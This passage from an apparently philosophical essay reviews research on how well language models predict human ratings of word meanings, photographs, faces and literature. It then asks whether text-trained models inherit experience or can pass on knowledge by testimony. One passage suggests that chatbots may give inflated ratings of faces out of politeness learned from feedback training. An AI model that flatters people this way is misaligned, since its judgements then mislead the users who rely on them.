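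Chen and colleagues think that taste and smell did worst partly because people find them hard to put into words, which fits the difficulty of describing Vegemite. But the low correlations are weak evidence for this. More than 80 per cent of the words scored below 1 for taste, and much of a rank correlation depends on getting such words in the right order. Whether "longing" has slightly more taste than "justice" hardly matters, and people's answers to such questions must be largely noise. Taste did comparatively well on the share of the variation in ratings that the equation explained, a measure that depends less on order. The embeddings could tell foods from other things but were much worse at the fine ranking. People seem to have the same difficulty, judging by the groups of ten in Lee's study.

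### Rating a feature and thinking of it

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two kinds of task. In the rating task, the models judged how far each of 751 English nouns was related to 14 named features, such as colour, taste or smell, emotion and movement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with its ratings correlating with human ratings at 0.76 on average. The paper gives the ceiling as about 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, but these figures may measure different things. If two groups of people would agree at 0.78, a noise-free predictor could reach the square root of that, or 0.88. On that reading, Sonnet matched a group of people about as well as another group would, but could have done better.

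The best models did very well on the five sensory features. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.89, while agreement among people reached only 0.91 even on visual form, where it was highest. Size made a big difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.73 with 70 billion. The general conclusion that Xu and colleagues drew from older models therefore no longer holds, at least for the senses. Models were still weak on movement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.19 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12, and larger models were not consistently better than small ones.

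In the other task, the models had to think of the features themselves, listing four properties, situations or associations for each of a set of abstract nouns. For "art", someone might list a painting (which involves the senses), awe (a feeling) or creativity (only a related idea). The researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and verbal kinds, calculated each kind's share for every word, and correlated the shares with those from an earlier experiment on people. The best model's correlation was 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97. Models gave more purely verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and the larger ones did no better.

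Part of this large gap may come from how the comparison was made, since the people responded to German words and the models answered in English. However, a second experiment with different abstract words gave much the same result, with a best score of about 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91. The gap may also arise because companies train chatbots to give helpful, general answers. A person asked about "art" may remember a dull afternoon in a museum, which a chatbot is less likely to mention. Another language model did most of the sorting, but the scores hardly changed when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand.

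Chlapanis and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. The models scored higher on concrete words, between 0.29 and 0.53, but people's agreement was still above 0.9. When nobody tells a model which features matter, it seems to choose differently from people even for ordinary objects.

The two tasks give different results because a rating question supplies part of the answer. When asked how strongly "art" relates to emotion, a model only needs to find a connection between the two, and text contains plenty. In the listing task, the model has to produce the first associations itself, and what comes to mind first for people depends partly on their own past.

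The study also examined two small Gemma models from Google with a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. For most of the 14 rated features, it found an internal feature whose strength correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. This was true even for some senses on which the models gave poor ratings when asked. Choosing the best match out of many candidates will have raised these figures somewhat. Still, a model's answers may understate the information it contains.

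### Training a model on the ratings

If the information is there, a little extra training might bring it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extra training (fine-tuning) on people's ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to six senses and five parts of the body. On 1,572 other words, the correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The original model rated "shouter" fairly similarly for every sense and body part, while the trained one gave high ratings to hearing and to actions of the mouth, as people do.

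The improvement carried over from one language to the other. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, and training on English ratings raised the Dutch score from 0.13 to 0.64. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the English score for movement from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on a multiple-choice quiz about the senses barely improved the model's ratings.

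Wu and colleagues describe this as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but they measured only its answers, and a simpler account would also fit. The ratings of 2,358 words can't have taught the model how the other 1,572 things look or feel. More likely, it already had most of the relevant information from text and learned how people turn it into a number from 0 to 5. That would explain why the gains carried over from Dutch to English and why the quiz, which never used the scale, helped so little.

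It would also explain why scores depend so much on how researchers ask. In this study, GPT-4o-mini's vision ratings before training had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. For the same version of the model, the correlation was 0.33 in the study by Lee and colleagues, who asked about all six senses together and averaged ten answers. The two studies used different words, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. A low score from one prompt is therefore poor evidence that text lacks the information.

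Taste again improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, and Wu and colleagues also blame the human ratings, most of which lie close to zero.

### Whether pictures help

Comparing text-only models with multimodal models, which also learn from images or sound, should show what words leave out. The results so far conflict. Xu and colleagues found that the two models trained on images matched people better on features related to vision. In a commentary on that study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that the gains were largest for concreteness and imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. They take this as evidence that vision adds something to knowledge gained from language.

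Marjieh and colleagues had found no such benefit from training on pictures. GPT-4 improved on the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which it could not have learned from pictures. They attributed the improvement to better training on text. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o, which could also process sound and video, did much worse than GPT-4 on vision.

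None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images, because the models also differ in size, text and later training, and companies disclose little about any of these. The rating scores in *The Grounding Gap* allow a closer comparison. Alibaba's Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81 on the sensory features, while Qwen 3-VL, the version of the same size that takes images, scored 0.30. At 4 billion parameters, the text-only model again scored higher, 0.32 to 0.19. Learning from pictures evidently doesn't guarantee better answers to questions about words.

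Ciaccio and Rinaldi also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If people have written down most of what they would say when asked to rate a word for vision, pictures can add little to this kind of test. Pictures might matter much more for a question whose answer nobody has written down, such as which of two particular leaves is greener.

### Predicting a report and tasting the soup

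All these scores measure how well a model predicts what people report on average. This differs from judging by one's own senses, and a high score can be easier to get without them. The formula that scaled agreement between groups of ten up to groups of twenty can also scale it down to individuals. If two groups of ten agree at 0.70 about vision, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, two individuals would agree at only about 0.19, and one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.4 with the average of many. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.69, so it predicted the average better than a typical sighted rater would. This is because each rater has her own habits and makes her own slips, which largely cancel out in an average.

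A prediction that is right on average can also be wrong for some people. Five of the 103 English speakers in the colour-naming experiment failed a test for colour blindness. If a colour-blind woman says that a certain red and green look alike to her, she is reporting her experience correctly, even though a model that rates them as very different correctly predicts what most people say. The model could probably predict her answer too if told that she was colour-blind, but it would be drawing on what many other people have written about colour blindness, while she was relying on what she saw.

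Model ratings can still be useful. One practical test, described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, is whether they can replace human ratings in a statistical analysis without meaningfully changing the results. A model that passed might be good enough for a psychologist who needs ratings of 10,000 words.

The difference matters more when the description is wrong. Suppose a cook has filled the sugar jar with salt. A customer who stirs a spoonful into her coffee finds out at the first sip. A model given the words "coffee with sugar" will predict that she finds it sweet, and nothing in the words could correct that prediction. A photograph would hardly help, because salt and sugar look much the same.

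## Language models that predict what people find beautiful

A description of a thing's plain features can be good evidence that people will find it beautiful, even if Sibley was right that no such description can imply that it is graceful. Someone told only that one photograph shows a sunlit bay and another a blocked drain can guess which most people prefer. Researchers have used neural networks to measure how accurate such guesses can be.

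Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to predict the average beauty ratings of photographs from the internal activity of neural networks, some of which had learned from pictures, some from text and some from both. They used 900 photographs, each rated by 100 to 110 people. They call their preprint, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, a work in progress.

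### From a network's activity to a rating

Nobody had trained these networks to rate beauty. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Conwell and colleagues used these numbers much as Chen and colleagues used word embeddings. They fitted a weighted equation to 899 photographs, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 900. Each network's score is that of its best layer, which probably inflates every score slightly.

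They reported the scores as

share of explainable variance = *r*² / *c*²,

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual average ratings, and *c* is the noise ceiling, here the correlation to expect between the averages of two equally large groups of raters. For these photographs *c* was 0.988. A network whose predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.85 therefore scores 0.85²/0.988², or 74 per cent.

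The ceiling is so high because each average covers at least a hundred people, but individuals agreed much less. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, a peer-reviewed study of 180 networks, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) found that one person's beauty ratings of these photographs had an average correlation of only 0.75 with the mean of everyone else's.

The table gives the main results from the 2024 preprint. The last column converts each score back into a correlation.

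| What the prediction used | Share of explainable variance | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the words in a machine-written caption | 19% | 0.44 |
| The same caption, processed by GPT-2 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Best combination of captions and text model | 60% | 0.76 |
| Photograph, best network trained on pictures alone | 75% | 0.85 |
| Photograph, networks trained on pictures with captions | 80.5–87% | 0.89–0.92 |

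### Pictures without words

The best network trained only on pictures learned from about a billion of them, without captions or category labels. So a system can work out, without words, much of what makes people on average prefer one photograph to another. It does need training on pictures, since networks with random weights did far worse in the 2025 study.

The networks in the last row are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. The captions may not explain their higher scores, because CLIP also learned from a different and undisclosed set of 400 million pictures. For a fairer comparison, Conwell and colleagues used networks of three sizes that had all learned from the same 15 million pictures. Some had learned from the pictures alone, some by matching them to captions, and some in both ways. Matching alone gave no reliable advantage over pictures alone,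 but doing both added about 7 percentage points.

Some of that gain may come from testimony. Conwell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that people who post pictures online often add captions like "a picture of a beautiful sunset". A network that learns to match such captions with pictures is partly learning from many bare verdicts which pictures people call beautiful.

### Captions in place of pictures

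To find out how much words convey on their own, the researchers captioned each photograph using a program that passed CLIP's numbers for it to GPT-2, an early language model, which wrote a short caption. They then gave GPT-2 only the caption and fitted their equation to its activity. The score fell from about 85 per cent to 39. It fell to 19 when they used only how many times each word appeared in the caption, which ignores how words combine and which words have similar meanings.

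The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on the programs used. A larger version of GPT-2 did no better with the same captions, but S-BERT, a model designed to represent whole sentences, scored 52 per cent. With captions from a different program, S-BERT scored 60 per cent according to the paper's table (58 in its text).

A score of 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for a typical viewer. So an equation that used short machine-written captions predicted the average rating about as well as the ratings of a person who had seen the photographs. As with GPT-4's ratings of words, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the viewer was not trying to guess the average and the researchers had fitted the equation to the average ratings of 899 other photographs. No viewer had seen those averages.

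Captions like these probably succeed mainly because they indicate the kind of thing a photograph shows. The word "bay" distinguishes a bay from a drain but not from another bay. The caption scores cover all 900 photographs together, so they don't show how much the captions convey about differences between photographs of the same kind of thing.

Fuller descriptions should help, and there is some evidence that they do. *Bridging Cognitive Gap* (2025) reports that an AI system's scores for artworks came closer to people's when the system first wrote longer descriptions of the works. But the system could see the pictures, so this doesn't show how well a text-only model would do with a good critic's description.

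### What the equation shows about testimony

Evelyn heard a verdict on *Citizen Kane* without a description, whereas the equation relied mostly on descriptions that gave no verdict, together with the ratings of other photographs. A person doing the same would read captions for 899 photographs she had never seen, learn how beautiful people found each one, and then read a caption for one more. If she concluded that people would probably like it, she would be extrapolating from a record, as Ana did with her friend's record on films, rather than taking anyone's word that this photograph is beautiful.

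A verdict alone might have served her just as well. One viewer's ratings correlate with everybody else's at about 0.75, so a single viewer's rating accounts for about 58 per cent of the explainable variance, nearly as much as the best captions. This comparison favours verdicts, because a rating on a numerical scale is more informative than the word "beautiful". Still, she would have learned roughly as much about what people on average think from a stranger's rating as from a caption and 899 other ratings.

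Conwell and colleagues suggest that the gap between the scores for photographs and captions could measure how far beauty resists description, which they think is a matter of degree. But changing the programs roughly halved the gap, so it also depends on the quality of the captions and text models. They accept that some descriptions communicate beauty better than others, and they would like to use captions written by people.

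The high scores of the picture-only networks show that the equation could predict ratings without words. A skilled writer might still be able to supply much of the same information, so the scores do not show that beauty is beyond words. The fitted weights also do not amount to a general idea of beauty. In the 2025 study, an equation fitted to landscapes in one collection predicted ratings of landscapes in another with a correlation of about 0.45, but one fitted to faces had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the other collection's photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes.

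### Predicting the average verdict

Like the ratings of words, all the scores so far concern the average verdict. Matching one person's taste is a different task, and so is making one's own judgement.

Some developers make the average verdict the explicit goal. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty*, trained a model to score photographs partly by giving it a reward close to

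exp(−½((*o* − *s*)/*σ*)²),

where *o* is the model's score, *s* is the average human rating and *σ* determines how quickly the reward shrinks as the two move apart. A second reward encouraged the model to put photographs in the same order as people do. Liu and colleagues quote Kant's claim that there is no objective rule of taste. But Kant also denied that a hundred voices could prove a poem beautiful, and in this training the average of many voices is the right answer by definition.

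General-purpose chatbots can come fairly close to people's average ratings without such training. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that sells beauty advice. Three of the models ranked the faces much as people did on average, with correlations of about 0.75. Grok's correlation was 0.58, about the same as a typical individual rater's.

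The models were much worse at matching the ratings themselves. On a scale from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average), people gave the faces a mean of 3.0, while the models' means ranged from 4.4 to 5.2. If 4 means average, people rated these faces distinctly below it, so perhaps the raters were harsh. The models also used a narrower range of scores. Other things being equal, people rated male faces 0.65 points below female ones, compared with a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 for the models.

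*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared 511 people's ratings of 347 photographs of many kinds with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025. The models again gave higher scores than people, by about 1.3 to 1.4 points on average on a nine-point scale. Even so, the models' ratings were closer to the human average than a typical individual's were.

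In both studies the models received the photographs, so the results don't show what someone could learn about beauty from text alone.

### Matching one person's taste

A system that predicts average ratings well can still predict a particular person's ratings poorly. In their 2025 study, Conwell and colleagues also fitted their equations to the ratings of individual people. The correlation for beauty averaged 0.43, and ranged from −0.08 for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable. People with typical tastes were easier to predict. In the study's second collection of images, people agreed more about landscapes than about art. One person's ratings correlated with everybody else's at 0.58 on average for landscapes and 0.28 for art. The networks also predicted average ratings least well for art.

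One way to improve on this is to ask people what they like. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A chatbot then asked each person 35 questions about their tastes. The researchers combined a vision network adjusted to the person's ratings with features that a language model devised partly from the interview. They tested the system on 45 photographs they had held back.

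The average error was 0.549 points for the full system and 0.561 for the vision network alone, an improvement of 2.3 per cent. Without the interviews, the language model's features brought no significant improvement. So what people said about their tastes helped, but only slightly once the system had more than 200 of their ratings. It helped more when a person gave a photograph the top score. The error on those 59 test ratings fell by 21 per cent on average.

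Other participants tried to predict the same scores from the same ratings and summaries of the interviews. They did worse than any of the AI systems, and their mistakes tended towards their own ratings. Hearing about someone else's taste evidently doesn't let people set their own aside.

More surprisingly, the system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings they gave more than two weeks later. The researchers suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than her future self can, but chance fluctuation in the ratings is a simpler explanation. Suppose each rating is her settled opinion plus an independent fluctuation with standard deviation *σ*. The difference between her two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2*σ*, but if a system knew her settled opinion exactly, its error in predicting her first rating would have a standard deviation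 of only *σ*. The system could therefore do as well as she did even if its estimate of her settled opinion had an independent error as large as the fluctuation. The result shows that ratings fluctuate, but not that the system knows her taste better than she does.

### Making a judgement of one's own

The models' generous ratings are hard to interpret because they could be predictions or judgements. Someone who predicts that most people will give a face a 5 must correct herself if she learns that they gave it a 3, but someone who thinks the face deserves a 5 can say that the others are too harsh. The researchers at the beauty company asked each model how attractive "you think this face is", which is a request for a judgement, but scored the answers as predictions. The ratings were too high as predictions, but as judgements they might express disagreement with the human raters.

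The models' ratings might also reflect politeness. Grandas and colleagues note that training on people's feedback tends to make chatbots agreeable. It would help to also ask each model what average rating it thinks people gave. If people gave a face an average of 3, and a model rated it 5 but correctly predicted the 3, then its own rating wasn't a prediction of theirs. That still wouldn't show whether the model was judging the face or being polite.

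We might expect judging something for oneself to involve responding to it, and people's responses to beauty are partly bodily. In the study of 347 photographs, Abe and colleagues also asked about bodily sensations. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for photographs they found more beautiful. The models mostly showed no such link, and tended instead to associate beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. But the models' answers matched people's on most of the emotions that go with beauty, such as joy and admiration.

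Abe and colleagues think that sensations inside the body may be especially hard to learn about from language, because people describe them poorly and inconsistently. But they acknowledge that the comparison is not very clean. People clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Companies may also train models to avoid suggesting that they have bodies, and Anthropic has published such a principle for its Claude models.

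Even a perfect match would not have shown that the models felt anything, because a model could learn from text that people feel beauty in the stomach, just as it can learn that lemons are sour. The mismatch is evidence about what the models can predict, and they could have matched people's beauty ratings without any bodily response.

### When the model has the work itself

A text-only model can know a painting only through words about it, which are at best a surrogate, but a poem or novel is made of words, so the model can have the work itself. Anyone who says that a language model can't judge a poem first-hand therefore has to say that it lacks something other than access to the work, something readers have, such as the experience of being moved or memories of the things the poem describes.

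Famous works are poor tests of this because a model that calls *Middlemarch* a masterpiece may be repeating critics, much as Evelyn could repeat the editor. Researchers therefore need texts that nobody has reviewed. *CLIN* (2026) describes a test on 200 short Persian literary texts, half by people and half by the older model GPT-3.5. Five people rated each text for qualities such as originality and emotion, and the researchers compared their average ratings with those of other models.

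This target is again an average rating, and a less reliable one than in the photograph studies. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.3, for example, the averages of two groups of five would correlate at only about 0.68, so a model could often miss the average just because of noise in the ratings.

It also matters whose verdict a model is supposed to match. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a test of how well models write, 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers chose between human and AI passages with the same content, without being told which was which. When two such groups prefer different passages, a model can't match both with a single verdict.

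Experts may also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity in stories. Raters agreed only moderately on individual tests but strongly on the total. A model could give a story the same total as the experts but pass it on different tests. By Hills's standards, it would then have the right verdict without understanding why it was right.

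Early comparisons between models and people were fairly encouraging. The same paper reports that when models were given the instructions written for human raters, their ratings tracked experts' judgements, and that GPT-4's scores for summaries correlated at 0.51 with people's. Summaries are easier to judge than literature, though, since a reader can check them against the original.

More recent work often reports how well models agree with one another, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94 per cent agreement between model evaluations of literary works, but adds that researchers still need to compare different families of models. Evaluators that had learned the same preferences would be expected to agree closely. The four chatbots that rated faces, for example, mostly agreed with one another more closely than with people.

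*LitReview Arena* (2026) found this problem in reviews of scientific literature. Two models from different companies agreed with each other more than 70 per cent of the time on every quality measured, including those on which they often disagreed with experts. The experts agreed with one another 86 per cent of the time about which review was more useful overall, so differences in taste alone don't explain the models' disagreement with them. The researchers suspect that both models favoured fluent, well-formatted text and gave too little weight to whether its claims had support. A test on stories could miss a similar bias if the good stories were also the most polished. Including rough but original stories alongside smooth ones with little substance would make the bias easier to detect.

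## What a model trained on human reports has been given

Tests of ratings and verdicts measure how closely a model's answers match people's. They leave open what the model has gained from all that text. One proposal is that it has inherited human experience. According to *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026), Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard speak of "inherited phenomenology", because people produced the training data and their concepts depend on having human bodies. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

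1. The way people describe the world depends on their bodies and senses, which affect what they notice, compare and group together.
2. A very large collection of text preserves much of this in its patterns, such as which foods writers compare to lemons.
3. Training a model to predict the text gives the model many of the same patterns.
4. A system that has the patterns has inherited the experience that produced them.
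5. So a model trained on text alone has inherited human embodied experience.

Few people would dispute premise 1. The rating studies support premises 2 and 3 for colours and many other things, but less well for movement and for facts that writers rarely mention.

Critics mostly attack premise 4. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) recounts Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 story of an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on different islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages and then tries to impersonate one of them, but it has never observed either island. Bender and Koller argue that its replies have no connection with what the two people are discussing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes language models as epistemic parasites, which depend on people having already connected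 words with the world. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy accept that models learning from word patterns approximate human judgements of similarity. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they deny that such models capture the perceptions, goals and beliefs that words carry.

Defenders usually claim less than step 5. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has no body. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) even denies that first-hand experience matters for giving expressions their meaning, but holds that communication still requires a shared framework of embodiment. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, and the word "Vegemite" in a model's answer refers to Vegemite, it doesn't follow that the model knows what Vegemite tastes like. David Lewis could refer to Vegemite too, and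 he said that he didn't know what it tasted like.

The word "inherited" makes premise 4 sound stronger than it is. A woman may inherit her grandfather's letters from the war, but not his memories of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* compares concepts to entries in a codebook. Text contains the labels of the entries and the relations among them, but not their contents. On this account, a model has inherited the structure of people's reports about their experience, which is a lot, but less than premise 4 claims.

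### Whether training is being told something

A traveller who asks a railway clerk about the train to Porto recognises that the clerk is telling her something, and she takes his word for it. Nothing like this happens when a language model is trained, because training only makes the model better at predicting the next fragment of each passage. The sentence "Vegemite is delicious" could come from an advertisement, a novel or a sarcastic review, and in each case it is text to predict. The closest human comparison may be a scholar who studies a vast archive to learn how people talk, and who could become very good at predicting what they would say without taking anyone's word for anything.

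The main views of testimony all have trouble fitting this process. A text-only model cannot have the independent reasons for trust that reductionists require, because text is all it has. Agreement among texts is good evidence only if the writers didn't copy one another, and the model would have to learn that from texts too. So a reductionist should deny that training gives a model knowledge by testimony, however accurate its answers are.

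Non-reductionists are more generous, but they grant the right to believe to a hearer whom someone is telling something. If they extended it to every sentence in the training data, it would cover novels too. Philosophers who think testimony only passes on a speaker's knowledge would have to identify that speaker, and a model's answer usually draws on many writers, only some of whom knew the subject. Jennifer Lackey's view, which bases knowledge from testimony on the reliability of the words, fits best. But it describes how a hearer comes to know something, and it is unclear whether a model in training is a hearer.

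It therefore seems better to say that training extracts patterns from testimony than to call training itself testimony. Reynolds also holds that a text-only system can support genuine epistemic achievements, though its role differs from that of a speaker or a hearer. He asks instead how mistakes get corrected. When cooks burn caramel and rewrite their recipes, a model trained on the new recipes benefits from the correction. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, in contrast to live answerability, in which a new discrepancy can still change the answer. If a restaurant's good chef leaves after training ends, a text-only model will go on praising the food, because no information about the change can reach it.

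The corrections a model inherits are also only as good as the aims of the people who made them. Reynolds gives the example of dense propaganda, which its writers revise to please a party or persuade an audience. A model trained on it would inherit the effects of those revisions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that a model can learn truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback. With the wrong data, a model could treat apples as rainbow-coloured.

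Conversation with a chatbot is closer to ordinary telling. A user can say that a restaurant's chef has left, and the model can use this in its next answer. But the correction normally lasts only for that conversation, because the model's parameters don't change. Other users will get the old praise unless the system stores the correction or looks up recent reviews.

### What the explanations imply for a text-only model

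Pessimists had human hearers in mind when they offered several explanations of why testimony fails in certain domains. It is disputed whether a model can believe anything. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats belief as a degree of confidence, measurable as a probability. It reports that models respond with low confidence to irrelevant evidence, as they should, but depart from the rules of probability in other ways. Models may have beliefs in this undemanding sense. Some of the pessimists' explanations apply to a model even if it has no beliefs.

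Unreliability is one of them, since a thermometer can be unreliable too. If Aaron Meskin is right that snobbery distorts verdicts on art, a model trained on those verdicts will reproduce the distortion. More text removes only the errors that differ from writer to writer. Suppose that reviewers overrate a famous wine by one point on average, and that their scores vary around this average with a standard deviation of two points. If the reviews are otherwise independent, the typical error in the average of *n* reviews is

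√(1² + 2²/*n*).

The error is about 1.02 points for 100 reviews and 1.0002 for 10,000, so it never falls below the one-point bias that the reviewers share. A blind tasting could expose that bias and supply better data, but nobody has an equivalent test for the greatness of *Citizen Kane*.

More text would not help if the trouble is a lack of acquaintance with a painting or a soup. A poem is different, because the model can have the poem itself. Pictures would supply some of what is missing, and a test could show whether a system detects features of a painting that nobody has described. But by acquaintance most pessimists mean an experience of the object, and a camera records a painting's colours, presumably without experiencing them. Agreement with people's ratings, however close, would not show whether a model is like the camera in this respect. The appeal to acquaintance applies in full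 only to something that can have experiences, so it is an odd criticism of a model that has none.

A model is in one way better placed to gain moral understanding than Eleanor, who was told only that eating meat is wrong, because its training text contains the arguments on both sides. Hills defines understanding largely as a set of abilities, so researchers can test for most of it, for example by changing one relevant detail of a case, then one irrelevant detail, and checking which change alters the verdict. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* draws the distinction such a test needs: producing morally appropriate answers versus producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. More varied training could plausibly improve a model's results. Hills also requires a person to believe that the reasons are reasons, but someone who doubts that models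 have beliefs could still use the tests. Brophy (2025) similarly proposes, in *Black Box Deployed*, to evaluate artificial moral agents by functional criteria such as sensitivity to context, because their inner workings are opaque.

The complaint about autonomy hardly applies to models. Unlike Eleanor, who gave up a chance to make up her own mind, a model had no mind of its own before training. More data or a test would not change this. The complaint may well apply to people who let a model decide for them.

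Guy Fletcher's account, that moral judgements are closely connected with anger and guilt, implies that a model without such feelings lacks something. Learning from text when people feel angry is different from feeling angry, and asking a model whether it feels anger would not settle the question. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, examined two families of models at 66 stages of their initial training, and one family after further training as well. The stock phrasing chatbots use to deny having minds was almost absent from the initial text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence about a model's own states only if it refers to those states and they cause it, and that these reports do not meet those conditions. A chatbot's statement that it feels nothing, or that it feels sad, is therefore poor evidence of what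 it feels.

The easiest explanation to test is that the model lacks an ability. Knowing what Vegemite tastes like seems to involve being able to recognise it, and a text-only model cannot take a recognition test because it has no way to receive a sample. More text wouldn't change that, but a chemical sensor might. A machine that sorts Vegemite from Marmite clearly has the ability to recognise them, whether or not it believes anything. Imagining the taste is the part of the ability that seems to require an experience.

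### Nothing to recombine

A person who hears Vegemite described can combine her memories of a stock cube and rising dough to imagine the taste. A text-only model may have no experiences, in which case the description directs it only to other words, such as "miso" and "umami". Someone blind from birth is much better placed than such a model because she remembers sounds, textures, pain and embarrassment, so she knows in general what it is for things to seem a certain way to her. On Cath's grades, she can have silver knowledge of many things she has never experienced, while a model without experiences would be limited to bronze in every case.

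The main reply is that structure learned from text could do for a model what memories do for people. The best evidence for this comes from a model trained on the board game Othello. As Reynolds describes it, the model was trained only to predict legal moves from sequences of moves. Li and colleagues found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's output. So a model trained on sequences can learn something that is not explicit in them.

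Reynolds points out that Othello is a favourable case, because the moves determine the position of the pieces. Nothing written about Vegemite comes close to determining its taste. Still, relations among concepts can determine more than one might expect. Suppose six colour names are evenly spaced around a circle. The names can be matched to the colours in 12 ways that keep every distance the same, namely six rotations and a mirror image of each. Knowing that yellow is the lightest leaves two, and a fact that separates the red side from the blue side leaves one. Someone who could see and knew enough such facts could match every name to the right colour without being shown an example.

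But this person has colours to attach the names to, and the structure only tells her which name goes with which colour. A model may have nothing to attach them to. Whether that matters depends on the task. For predicting which dishes people will like with Vegemite, the structure may work as well as a remembered taste, or better, since it draws on many people's opinions. David Chalmers distinguishes sensory grounding from thought in general, and a system probably doesn't need taste buds to reason about the price of yeast. But only someone who can taste could learn from the structure what Vegemite tastes like, because only she has tastes to match to it.

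Training on images partly changes this. Lee and colleagues ask whether such "superficial" input is enough or whether human-like understanding of language needs deeper embodiment. Reynolds is more specific about what is missing. A model trained on pictures and captions inherits how people chose, framed and described them. Connecting a camera lets the system respond to what is in front of it now, which should help it recognise objects but not, by itself, measure them or learn from the results of an action.

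A robot could do those things too. A robot cook with a salt sensor could measure the soup, compare the result with the recipe and add water. Unlike a text-only model, it would detect the mistake if someone filled the sugar jar with salt. A robot that flaked stone could adjust each blow according to what came off the last one. Such robots might acquire many of the abilities that words alone can't pass on. They would also have sensor readings to recombine, but these would be very unlike human tastes, so a remark that a sauce is "sharp but round" might still mean little to them. *Machines of Meaning*, which emphasizes shared embodiment, would suggest the same. We could not tell from the robots' success whether salt tasted of anything to them.

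### Lackey's teacher and the chatbot

People increasingly take a model's word for things, so it matters whether they can learn from a source that may believe nothing. If Lackey's creationist schoolteacher can pass on knowledge of evolution without believing in it, a model's lack of belief does not by itself prevent people from learning from it.

The teacher also differs from the model because she knows what her textbooks say, intends to report it, and would correct a pupil who misheard her. Some philosophers argue that a machine's output cannot count as testimony, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for it. A user who accepts this could still learn from a chatbot the way we learn from a thermometer. Either way, the user can learn from the output only if it is reliable on the matter in question.

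People can probably learn some facts about taste from a chatbot. If it tells a cook that risotto alla milanese tastes of saffron, the claim goes back to thousands of people who have eaten the dish, and the cook can come to know it, just as pupils can learn facts from a teacher. But no one will learn from the chatbot what saffron tastes like.

Beauty is a harder case. When a chatbot calls the Taj Mahal beautiful, it passes on a reputation, and an optimist can say that the user learns from the people who saw the building. But if the chatbot calls a new, unreviewed film superb after processing only a plot summary, no one in the chain has seen the film, whereas the teacher's textbooks rested on research that somebody had done. The chatbot's answer is a prediction, and the user is entitled at most to think that the film may be good.

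A chatbot's wording can hide its reliance on other people's reports. A person who says that lobster rolls are delicious implies that she has tried them. If a chatbot says so, a sensible user will take it to be speaking for reviewers, just as the man who praised the Sardinian seafood was speaking for Sue, who had eaten it. A phrase such as "it melts in the mouth" makes it easier to forget that the chatbot is speaking for others.

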